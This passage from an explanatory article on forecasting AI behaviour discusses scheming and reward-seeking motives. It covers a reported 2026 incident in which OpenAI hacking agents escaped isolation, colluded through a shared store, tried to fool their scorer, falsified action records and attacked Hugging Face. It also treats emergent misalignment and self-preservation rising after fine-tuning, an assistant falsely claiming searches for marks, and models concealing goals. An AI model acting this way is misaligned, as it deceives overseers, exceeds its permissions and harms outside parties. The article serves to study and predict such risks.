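so the training record doesn't favour either one. The forecaster has to fall back on prior considerations, and these conflict. There are many possible long-term outcomes to scheme for, which favours scheming. But a schemer has to work out why high scores serve its purpose, and training may favour motives that skip this step. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that current models stay fairly close to the human writing they first learned from, so the best-scoring motives needn't win.

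A test that puts the motives in conflict can distinguish between them in ways the training record can't. A developer could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, in a situation where the model knows that the developer will then train the harmful tendency away. A model that seeks reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence in deployment should refuse and go on looking well behaved. A model with good motives should also refuse, so a refusal is evidence only against reward-seeking.

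A new affordance can also reveal a difference between motives that used to produce the same behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a model that wants a high number in the log file where its rewards are recorded. While it can't edit the file, the best it can do is pass the tests, so it behaves just like a model that wants to pass them. Once it can edit the file, it no longer has a reason to pass the tests. So a forecaster who hears that a model is about to gain a tool should ask which of the goals that fit the model's past behavior would lead it to use that tool.

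Mallen has since cautioned that the selection model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection affects its motives, and thinks this reflection might be the main influence on them. Motives may also keep changing after release, especially if copies of a model can remember things and communicate with one another. The selection model is therefore more useful for generating hypotheses and tests than for estimating probabilities.

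### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of copies of its models as agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. The agents were meant to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

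The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators into OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes conditions that differed in several ways at once from those of a single agent working on a feasible task. The software store let the agents do something that nobody had intended. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to exploit with the permitted flaw, which gave the agents a strong incentive to cheat. Once one agent had found something useful, hundreds could use it. After an agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

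Earlier frequencies would have been a good guide to part of this. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or appear to finish. A forecaster who combined that record with the share of impossible tasks would have expected a lot of cheating. In the same report, METR said it knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had judged it plausible that agents inside AI companies could start small operations without permission, but not ones that would withstand serious efforts to stop them.

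None of this gives a rate for hundreds of agents attacking another company together. Outsiders had few cases to count. OpenAI had more, because its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Someone who had counted those episodes could have forecast that the agents would find one another again. The rate of attacks would still have depended on which agents were included in the denominator. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents that used the message board, but if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, they were 3.5% of the total.

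The reported motive was to get a passing score. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the automated scorer, for example in learning how it worked. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and the model that produced them had taken part in the attack.

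A forecaster who had attributed this goal in advance could have predicted attempts to fool the scorer, but would also have needed to know what the agents believed. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. They didn't just submit it, because they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check. If the agents had known this, the same goal would have led them to submit their answers and stop, and they would have had much less reason to attack anyone.

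The goal of passing one's own task also fails to explain why some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but might help the others. Some of them thought they had already ruined their chances, so they would have had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training may also have taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. That would fit several narrow drives better than a single goal. But adding a wish to help other agents after learning that they did so is the kind of adjustment that can make any attributed goal fit the behavior.

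The people who investigated the attack hadn't found it obvious beforehand. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had got wrong before joining METR's investigation. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and that they wanted to steal the answers. She hadn't expected so much messaging, agents making sacrifices for one another, or elaborate attempts to falsify records of their own actions. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, a moderator wrote that people had long predicted the broad pattern, but admitted having made no accurate predictions of the details.

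The reference class "agents with impossible tasks and a way to communicate" and the goal "wants to fool the scorer" look right in hindsight, but both descriptions come from the attack, so the attack isn't evidence that either method would have predicted it. Correctly predicting what happens in new runs would still give the descriptions some support. If the agents mainly wanted to pass, giving them feasible tasks should greatly reduce both the cheating and the messages. If they also had a habit of helping one another, the messages should continue. METR couldn't run this test with the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and closed it even to OpenAI's own researchers.

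## Forecasting a model after new training

The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved in new ways partly because their circumstances had changed. New training instead changes the model itself. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, to change one thing about it, such as how it writes code. A forecaster then has to predict what else will change. Replaying old conversations through the new model can show much of this, but someone choosing between training sets needs a forecast before training starts.

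### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security holes in response to ordinary programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then produced statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world (described in Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips can have the same effect.

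Betley and colleagues found it by accident. Base rates would not have helped predict it, because nobody had a record of what models did after this kind of training.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when researchers trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course. The security holes alone therefore don't explain the change.

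### The persona account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, explain both results in terms of character. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training strengthens one persona, the helpful assistant. To forecast the effect of a new training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the example's reply to its prompt, and expect the model to become more like that character.

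Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is unlikely to be a competent, ethical assistant and may well be malicious. Training a model on such code should therefore make it more malicious in general. If the user asked for insecure code, writing it shows only a willingness to follow instructions, so the model's character should hardly change. The same reasoning also explains why a model trained on archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

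This applies the intentional stance to an imagined writer of the training data, and as elsewhere, the stance allows different predictions. Bad medical advice could come from someone malicious, sarcastic or ignorant, and each would behave differently when asked about politics. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

Some of the best evidence for it comes from models' internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examined a model before any harmful training and identified a small part of its internal activity that seemed to represent persona. Blocking that part throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

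Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models on either replies written in an evil character or replies containing incorrect advice. The evil-character replies made models much more misaligned. The incorrect advice had almost no effect on misalignment but lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. This is only weak support for the persona account, since nearly any theory would predict that openly malicious examples do more harm than mistaken ones.

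### Similarity to the training data

A rival account bases forecasts on similarity to the training data rather than on character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts and measured how closely the original model's internal activity on each resembled its average activity on the training prompts. After harmful fine-tuning, the model gave more evil replies to prompts closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and evil was −0.73. The correlation would probably be weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 and reported the part of the model where the correlation was strongest.

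The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, though the content stayed the same. A forecaster who asked only what kind of person gives dangerous medical advice would probably not have predicted such a large drop. When Li and colleagues instructed a model to act evil, instead of training it on harmful data, distance from the training data made no difference. They conclude that harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to an evil persona.

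The two accounts are partly compatible. Distance helps a forecaster predict which prompts will bring out the misbehaviour, but only once they know that the data are harmful, while the persona account also predicts the kind of misbehaviour. A third group of explanations concerns the training process. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

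Other researchers have used a model's internal activity before training to forecast its behavior afterward. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that this activity partly predicted which questions a model would answer worst after fine-tuning. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted changes that keyword filters missed entirely, but its forecasts could be much too low. In one test it predicted a rate of 23.2%, but the rate after training was 63.4%.

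### Ten ways to predict a side effect

The closest thing to a direct contest between these approaches comes from Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They studied 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and caring about the user. They strengthened each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that tell the model to show the trait
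- eight example replies placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example replies
- reinforcement learning, with a grader's score for the trait as the reward.

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model from before its training as an assistant, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, since a base model has no system prompt, for example. After strengthening one trait, Hunter and colleagues measured all the others. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

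S(A → B) = score for B after strengthening A − score for B before.

They get these scores by converting a grader's marks out of 100 into log-odds and dividing by the standard deviation, so a spillover of 1 is a shift of one standard deviation. The table gives the rank correlation between each set of forecasts and the spillover that fine-tuning caused.

| Forecast of how fine-tuning towards A will change B | Rank correlation |
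|---|---|
| The change in B when the other two models had the same fine-tuning | 0.71 |
| The change in B when a system prompt told the same model to show A | 0.58 |
| The average change in B when the same model was fine-tuned towards each of the other traits | 0.58 |
| The change in B when reinforcement learning strengthened A in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's prediction | About 0.35 |
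| The change in B after fine-tuning on examples chosen to show no trait in particular | 0.34 |
| The correlation between A and B in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The change in A after fine-tuning towards B | 0.18 |

Example replies in the prompt, the tenth method, worked well for the base model (0.67) and badly for its finished sibling (0.16).

The measurements at the top of the table predicted much better than the reasoning lower down. The best predictor is a reference class of other models given the same training. Two of the three models are close relatives, which probably helped. All three also learned from the same example replies, so any quirks in those replies would have affected them all. A developer who first tries its own data on another model would also benefit from using the same replies. A system prompt is a less accurate guide but requires no training.

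The average change from fine-tuning towards other traits ignores what the new training is for, so it is close to a pure base rate, but it did as well as the system prompt. Whichever trait the researchers trained for, Qwen3.5-9B tended to care less about the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim more often to be sentient. Across the 24 traits, this drift, as Hunter and colleagues call it, correlated at 0.88 with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, so fine-tuning seems to have partly undone the training that made the model an assistant. A forecaster who thought only about the character in the new examples would miss this drift.

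Claude Opus 5.5 could read the test questions and grading instructions but not the results. Hunter and colleagues gave it ten different sets of instructions, one of which told it to reason from the persona account. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly did better than letting Claude choose its own method. When forecasting themselves, the three models predicted the direction of change correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude. This is consistent with earlier evidence that models have little special knowledge of their own behaviour.

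Because these are rank correlations, a forecaster could score well while predicting changes twice as large as the real ones. Hunter and colleagues also left out 24 of their 240 runs because the intended trait had barely changed. Someone forecasting before training wouldn't know which runs to leave out.

### Where human psychology misled

To forecast from psychology, Hunter and colleagues matched each trait to its nearest counterpart in research on human personality. Narcissistic people, for instance, tend to be less honest and humble. If models inherit this pattern from human writing, training a model to be narcissistic should make it less honest and humble. Claude used the known human correlations to make a forecast for every pair of traits.

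For the pairs most strongly correlated in people, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.41 with the measured changes. For other pairs, some forecasts were badly wrong. The measured changes below are averages over the three models.

| Fine-tuning towards | Trait measured | Forecast from psychology | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Agreeableness | Rise | −0.52 |
| Cooperation | Caring about the user | Rise | −0.52 |
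| Cooperation | Complying with harmful requests | Fall | +0.84 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | Fall | +0.62 |
| Narcissism | Honesty and humility | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| Power-seeking | Honesty and humility | −0.74 | −0.04 |
| Certainty | Agreeableness | About 0 | −2.2 |

One problem is that a correlation between two traits is the same in both directions, but the effects of training often aren't. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as forecast, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility nearly unchanged. Training for spitefulness made models seek more power, while training for power-seeking hardly affected spitefulness.

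Traits may also group together differently in models than in people. When Hunter and colleagues looked for groups of traits that rose and fell together, they found the same three groups in all three models. One group included cooperation, honesty and rule-based ethics, and another included agreeableness and caring about the user. This may partly explain why training for cooperation didn't make the models kinder.

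Psychology did not help forecast self-preservation (the correlation was −0.14), which has no close counterpart among the human traits. This matters because harmless-looking training raised self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait. The largest increase, 1.10, came from training models to claim that they were sentient.

These failures count against a narrow version of the persona account. But training data also includes much fiction about sentient machines that resist being switched off, and a forecaster who thought of those characters might have predicted the rise in self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues consider the persona account right in its general direction but far from complete. In particular, it doesn't explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the same trait had such different side effects.

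### From one subject to another

A forecaster can also ask how far a single behaviour will spread. Suppose a model has learned to give dangerous medical advice. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that its rate of dangerous advice on other subjects follows a fairly simple formula,

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Here p_in is the rate of unsafe replies on the subject of the training data and p_out is the rate on another subject. The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The intercept α and slope β are specific to each pair of subjects, such as medicine and home repairs. Surprisingly, different models shared roughly the same line.

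Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe medical or sports advice, or on replies that flattered users by agreeing with their mistakes. They varied settings such as the learning rate and length of training, then measured the behaviour on the training subject and several others.

For a worked example, take a slope of 0.6, which is close to the measured slope between medicine and home repairs, and an assumed intercept of −0.8. Suppose a newly trained model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions. The probit of 90% is 1.28, so

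−0.8 + 0.6 × 1.28 = −0.03,

and converting −0.03 back gives a forecast of 49% for home repairs. If a gentler training run left the model unsafe on only 20% of medical questions, the same calculation would give 10%. Changing the usual training settings mostly moved models along the line, so the behaviour spread less mainly because the model had learned less of it in the first place.

The forecaster has to train the model and test it on one subject to get the first rate, so the formula reduces the testing needed, but not the training. The forecaster also needs results from earlier models to estimate the slope and intercept. The method is therefore based on frequencies, but it uses a learned relationship between two rates instead of a single base rate.

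To test it, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and forecast the fifth.

| | Unsafe advice | Excessive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 50 | 40 |
| Median R² | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative R² | 7 | 0 |
| Median error | 10.1 percentage points | 9.9 percentage points |

An R² of 1 means the forecasts were perfect. An R² of 0 means they were no better than always predicting the held-out model's own average rate on the other subject, and a negative R² means they were worse. This comparison is demanding because nobody would know that average in advance.

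Forecasts were better for excessive agreement, where the two rates were usually about equal. A model that learned to flatter users on legal questions usually flattered them about as much on financial ones. Unsafe advice had more exceptions. Between sports and medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Forecasts for OLMo-3-7B from sports to cooking had an R² of −6.81, which exaggerates how poor they were because the model's rates for cooking hardly varied. The typical error was 14.3 percentage points.

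The line for unsafe advice also changes if the developer trains only some of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Training only the last three layers usually gave a shallower slope than training only the first three. When both versions were unsafe on at least half of the questions about the training subject, the median rate of unsafe replies on other subjects was 28 percentage points lower for the version with the last layers trained. A developer who switches to training only some layers can't use a line fitted to ordinary fine-tuning.

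A forecaster also can't combine rates from different graders, because the measured rate depends on the grading instructions. On 547,156 replies about medicine and home repairs, the grader classed 25.4% as unsafe under the study's main instructions and 4.3% under a stricter set. Both sets gave roughly straight lines. But each test had at most 396 prompts, so the study can't show whether the lines continue down to rates as low as ChatGPT's for false claims about tools.

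### Forecasting from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before fine-tuning a model, how it would misbehave afterwards. Their AlignmentForecastBench contains over 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a specific failure more common. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, power-seeking and making things up. Some datasets contain one kind of bad behaviour throughout, some are harmless, and others are ordinary training conversations with bad examples mixed in.

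To find the answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each failure, asking each question 20 times. Each question has one misaligned option, such as congratulating a user who asks for agreement that putting all their savings into risky investments is smart. The answer to the forecasting question is "yes" only if the model picks misaligned options significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase is larger than the same model typically shows after training on harmless facts. The second condition excludes most of the drift that Hunter and colleagues measured, although a developer would care about that drift too.

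The test used the five strongest models and nine datasets, none of which the forecasters had trained on. This left 426 questions, and the answer to 22% of them was "yes". Chen and colleagues asked 17 frontier models for forecasts after showing them 100 training examples, a description of the model and its results before training. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The models being forecast scored lower, at 0.448, when asked about themselves.

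Frontier models made better forecasts when they were given the results of weaker models trained on the same data. This raised the AUROC for three of them from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Results from just one weaker model were enough for most of the gain.

Chen and colleagues then built a combined forecaster from four signals. One AI model searches the dataset and writes a short report on its harmful patterns, and another reads the report and scores how coherently the data push towards each failure. A logistic regression combines those scores with the failure's base rate and the model's behaviour before training,

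logit P(yes) = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × specific push + 2.40 × broad push − 0.19 × prior tendency.

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average in the earlier training runs. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If the base rate is one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 27%. If instead both readings of the data are one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%.

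The combined forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. Always forecasting 25%, roughly the rate in the earlier runs, would have scored 0.174. When Chen and colleagues gave the four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the regression, it ranked the cases by risk nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities were poor, with a Brier score of 0.206, worse than always forecasting 25%.

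### What each signal adds

Chen and colleagues also tested the signals separately. In this comparison, the four signals together scored 0.797, slightly less than before, because the regression had less training data.

| Signal | How the forecaster gets it | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of earlier training runs in which this failure became more common | 0.713 | 0.655 |
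| Specific push | AI reader's score for how coherently the data push towards this failure | 0.717 | 0.802 |
| Broad push | Highest such score for any of the failures | 0.688 | 0.809 |
| Prior tendency | How often the model picked misaligned options before training | 0.410 | 0.782 |

The base rate alone beat every frontier model that forecast directly from the data. But it is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between datasets. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases involving the same failure, the base rate's AUROC was exactly 0.5. Adding the model's prior tendency raised that to 0.700, and adding the readings of the data raised it to 0.792.

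The readings are the closest thing here to an attributed goal, since the reader judges whether the examples show a deliberate trait that the model might adopt or only scattered mistakes. They clearly helped in comparing datasets but added nothing within a single dataset, where the AUROC was 0.841 with or without them. The two readings are largely interchangeable, because a dataset that pushes hard towards one failure usually pushes towards many. That is why removing either one didn't worsen the forecasts, and why the negative coefficient on the specific push doesn't mean that such data are safer.

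Two other baselines used simple votes. One answered "yes" if most of the weaker models trained on the same dataset had developed the failure, and the other did so if the failure had appeared in most earlier runs, whatever the data. The combined forecaster beat both on AUROC, Brier score and accuracy, even though the first vote used actual results from the dataset in question, which the combined forecaster never saw. In Hunter and colleagues' study, results from other models were the best guide, but the researchers measured the size of each change rather than taking a vote.

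The score of 0.801 is less certain than 426 questions might suggest, since the questions came from only 27 fine-tuned models. When different models and datasets were randomly held out, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

The score is also for predicting answers to multiple-choice questions. In 15% of the "yes" cases outside the harmless datasets, the misaligned option became more common by less than one percentage point, which few users would notice. Chen and colleagues tried using the forecasts to clean a set of 1,000 ordinary training conversations, removing 244 that looked harmful. After training on the rest, GPT-4.1 gave slightly fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions than after training on the full set, but removing 244 conversations at random reduced them further. In long simulated conversations, they found no clear difference between GPT-4.1 trained on the cleaned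 set and on the full set.

### Small runs and frontier training

Frontier developers train their models in many stages, on far more data than these studies used. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned on 50 replies at a time, Chen and colleagues on 1,000 examples, and Mukherjee and colleagues on a few thousand. The studies also used models well behind the current frontier. The strongest models Chen and colleagues held out included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

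The kind of training may matter more than the amount. Much of a frontier developer's later training is reinforcement learning, and only Hunter and colleagues included it in their study. The side effects of reinforcement learning correlated at 0.42 with those of fine-tuning towards the same trait, but at 0.63 with those of reinforcement learning in the other models. Someone forecasting the effects of reinforcement learning should therefore look for past cases of it, even in a different model.

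Drift could also differ between small fine-tuning runs and the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In Qwen3.5-9B, small runs moved the model back towards its base version. Assistant training moves a model the other way, with far more data, so a forecast based on the average side effect of small runs could get the direction wrong. That average is probably a better guide when a company fine-tunes a finished model for its own customers.

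In most of these experiments, the data also contained obvious examples of the bad behaviour. A frontier developer will usually have filtered out such examples, and it may worry more about training that rewards good behaviour for the wrong reasons. An AI checking the data from that kind of training for harmful patterns might find nothing, because several motives can fit the same good behaviour.

The most promising way round these problems is to run the planned training on a smaller model first and measure what changes. The developer's own earlier releases can serve as further cases. Hunter and colleagues' best result supports this, but their larger model has 120 billion parameters and the amount of training was tiny. None of these studies tested whether a small model's side effects predict those of a frontier model after a full course of training. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating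 safety tests after any fine-tuning, even fine-tuning for cooperation, which sounds harmless.

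## Choosing between the methods and combining them

A developer that repeats its safety tests after fine-tuning learns how the new model does on those tests, but still has to forecast what the model will do for customers. To make that forecast, the developer has to decide which past cases to count and whether to trust a guess about the model's goals. Both decisions depend mostly on what has changed since those cases.

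### From a question to a forecast

In a hypothetical case, an assistant in ordinary chat falsely claims to have run a search in 30 of every 100,000 replies. A publisher now wants to use it for fact-checking and will score every reply automatically. The scorer gives extra marks for mentioning a search but has no access to the search log, and the assistant's instructions explain the scoring.

The forecaster starts by naming a quantity that someone else could measure, since a question like "Will it be honest?" can't be forecast. One such quantity is how many false claims about searches the model will make per 100,000 replies to the publisher in its second and third weeks of use, as counted by the current grader.

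Next, the forecaster lists what differs from the past cases. Here the model and the search tool are the same, but the topics and the scorer are new. Reweighting can deal with the new topics, but the scorer is a bigger problem because it rewards the behaviour in question.

The forecaster then looks for comparable cases. If other customers already use similar scorers, the assistant's replies for those customers are the obvious reference class, and partial pooling can help if there are only a few hundred replies. If there are no such customers, the developer may be able to create comparable cases by running the assistant with a copy of the scorer.

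If doubt remains, the forecaster writes down rival hypotheses about the assistant's goals, with a rate for each. One hypothesis should always be that nothing important has changed.

Finally, the forecaster keeps an attributed goal only if it predicts better than the base rate on cases that weren't used to come up with it. Suppose the developer has 40,000 chat replies that nobody has examined, and in half of them the user mentioned that someone would mark the answer. The base rate predicts 30 false claims per 100,000 replies, whether or not the user mentioned marks. A forecaster who thinks the assistant seeks high scores might predict 50 per 100,000 where the user mentioned marks and 10 per 100,000 elsewhere. If the grader finds 12 false claims, 10 of them in the half with marks, the goal-based forecast's total log score is 2.9 points higher than the base rate's. If the 12 are split evenly,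 it is 3.5 points lower, and the forecaster should drop the goal however well it explained the earlier cases.

The held-out cases should differ from the old ones in the same way the new case will. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of weighing the evidence in their combined forecaster. On new datasets, with weaker models that were already in the training data, flexible machine-learning methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for a simple logistic regression. On stronger models that were not in the training data, the flexible methods fell to between 0.74 and 0.77, while logistic regression scored 0.79.

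| What has changed | Where to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: same model, same uses | Count recent replies | Close cases are plentiful, so a goal has little to add |
| New version of the model | Replay old conversations, and keep the old rate as a check | Replay catches many large changes, but its own errors can exceed a small change |
| New mix of uses | Reweight the old rates | The total can change even if the rate within each use doesn't |
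| New affordance | Simulate the tool and count, using rival goals to decide what to simulate | No old case includes the tool, so the old counts set no limit |
| New incentive | Weight rival hypotheses, then update on early cases | Goals that looked alike before may now lead to different behaviour |
| High stakes and no cases | Give a range, test rival goals in simulation, and restrict what the model can do | Nobody can check the probability until the harm has happened |

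### How far to move from the base rate

The usual advice is to begin with the base rate and adjust it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of practice environments for AI forecasting agents, includes guidance to start with the typical outcome for the reference class, then consider the incentives of those involved, the rules and the latest developments. The agent should also label each piece of evidence as a fact, an inference or a guess. The "Base Rate First" prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) follows the same order.

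Kahneman and Tversky also gave a way to calculate the size of the adjustment. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. Asked which of two manuscripts will sell more, the editor is right 80% of the time. Doubling that and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough measure of how well the editor's impressions predict sales. The forecast moves that fraction of the way from the average to the impression,

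4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

A forecaster who uses attributed goals to predict which of two settings will produce more false claims could keep a similar record of how often those predictions are correct.

Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence on whether people forecast better from comparison classes or from what the actors want. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of tournaments, with questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Under an hour of training improved people's Brier scores (lower is better) by 6% to 12%, depending on the year. In the last year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Their average score, adjusted for the difficulty of the question, was 0.17 when they ticked "comparison classes" and 0.36 when they ticked "know the power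 players and their preferences", about the same as the 0.37 for explanations with no box ticked.

The forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so the better score for comparison classes may partly reflect who used them and when. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that the other principles played no role. In the first year, they trained one group in base rates and related methods, and another to think through causes and best and worst cases. The first group improved by 10% and the second by 11%. The results support starting from a base rate, but they don't show that reasoning about motives is useless. Also, a developer can investigate a model's goals by running it through something like 1,000 simulated crises, which forecasters can't do with a president.

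### Weighing two hypotheses

For the publisher's assistant, the forecaster considers two hypotheses. Under "as before", the scorer makes no difference and the rate stays at 30 per 100,000. Under "seeks a high score", the assistant claims a search whenever that is the easy way to earn marks, and the forecaster puts the rate at 600. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the forecast is

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 600 = 144 per 100,000.

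The figure of 144 is the right estimate of how many false claims to expect on average, but it describes what will happen poorly, because the rate isn't close to 144 under either hypothesis. A publisher that could tolerate 200 false claims but not 500 needs to know that there is a one in five chance of 600.

The weights should be based on evidence. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that when projects are too different to compare by cost, a forecaster can compare their percentage cost overruns instead. Similarly, a forecaster can look at how much rates of misbehaviour usually change. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in rates of harmful content over three launches. About half were smaller than 1.5-fold, eight were larger than twofold, and the largest was 17.9-fold. Going from 30 to 600 would be a 20-fold change, larger than any of them. Adding half a case to each outcome gives a probability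 of 0.5/28, or about 2%, for a change that large. If the model were just a new version, a weight of 0.02 would be easier to defend than 0.2. The forecaster's reason for a higher weight is that the publisher's scorer directly rewards false claims.

Now suppose the publisher tries the assistant on 1,000 questions. "As before" implies 0.3 false claims on average, and "seeks a high score" implies 6. If the replies are independent, the chance of exactly k false claims when the average is λ follows the Poisson formula,

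P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

For one false claim, this gives 0.222 under "as before" and 0.0149 under "seeks a high score". Bayes' rule multiplies each by its starting weight, so the new weight of "seeks a high score" is

(0.2 × 0.0149) / (0.2 × 0.0149 + 0.8 × 0.222) = 0.016,

or about 2%, and the forecast falls to about 39 per 100,000. Five false claims would have a probability of 0.000015 under "as before" and 0.161 under "seeks a high score". That would raise the weight of "seeks a high score" above 99.9% and the forecast to almost 600.

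The next table gives the forecast per 100,000 for three starting weights.

| Starting weight of "seeks a high score" | Before the trial | 0 false claims | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 41 | 30 | 31 | 45 | 231 | 597 |
| 0.2 | 144 | 30 | 39 | 173 | 526 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 315 | 32 | 66 | 356 | 579 | 600 |

The starting weight matters a great deal before the trial and after two or three false claims, but hardly at all after none or five. Two or three would occur only about 4% of the time under "as before" and 13% of the time under "seeks a high score", so a trial of this size will probably settle the question whatever the starting weight. Running it is a better use of time than debating whether the weight should be 0.1 or 0.3. A trial of 100 replies would be too small, because an assistant that sought a high score would still have a 55% chance of making no false claims.

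This calculation can't show that both hypotheses are wrong. After 15 false claims in 1,000 replies, the forecast would still be 600, because no weighted average of 30 and 600 can be higher. But at a rate of 600, the probability of 15 or more false claims is only about 0.14%. The forecaster should therefore check whether the more probable hypothesis could plausibly have produced the count, and add another hypothesis if it couldn't. The replies must also be close to independent. Five false claims in one long conversation may have a single cause and so amount to one event, which was evidence for "as before".

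### Both kinds of argument in risk reports

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues from both past models and attributed goals about how likely a model is to have a dangerous goal that it pursues consistently across many situations.

In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic first noted that customers had used earlier models widely, including for important work, without anyone seeing the warning signs such a goal would probably have produced. It then considered what goals training would give a model. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 rate its reinforcement learning tasks from 0 to 100 for how far they might encourage power-seeking, and apart from a few where the rating process failed, none scored above 18. From this evidence and its tests of the model itself, Anthropic concluded that the chance of such a goal was very low. Its April update on Claude Mythos Preview also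 included sections on past models and possible sources of misalignment (Anthropic, 2026).

The February report also states when the argument from experience applies. The earlier model must have had similar training, must not be dramatically less capable, and must have shown no significant warning signs despite many people looking for them. Anthropic's *Pilot risk report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4, sets similar conditions. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Writing down the limits of a reference class makes it harder to widen later.

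A clean record is weak evidence that a model lacks a goal if the model could have hidden it. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that the goal exists. If the goal would have shown itself 90% of the time, a clean record cuts that chance to about 1%. If it would have shown itself only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether the model could conceal its goal, which Anthropic thought very unlikely for Opus 4.6. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls a similar claim the most important one in Anthropic's August 2026 report, and describes many of the arguments as "hand-wavy".

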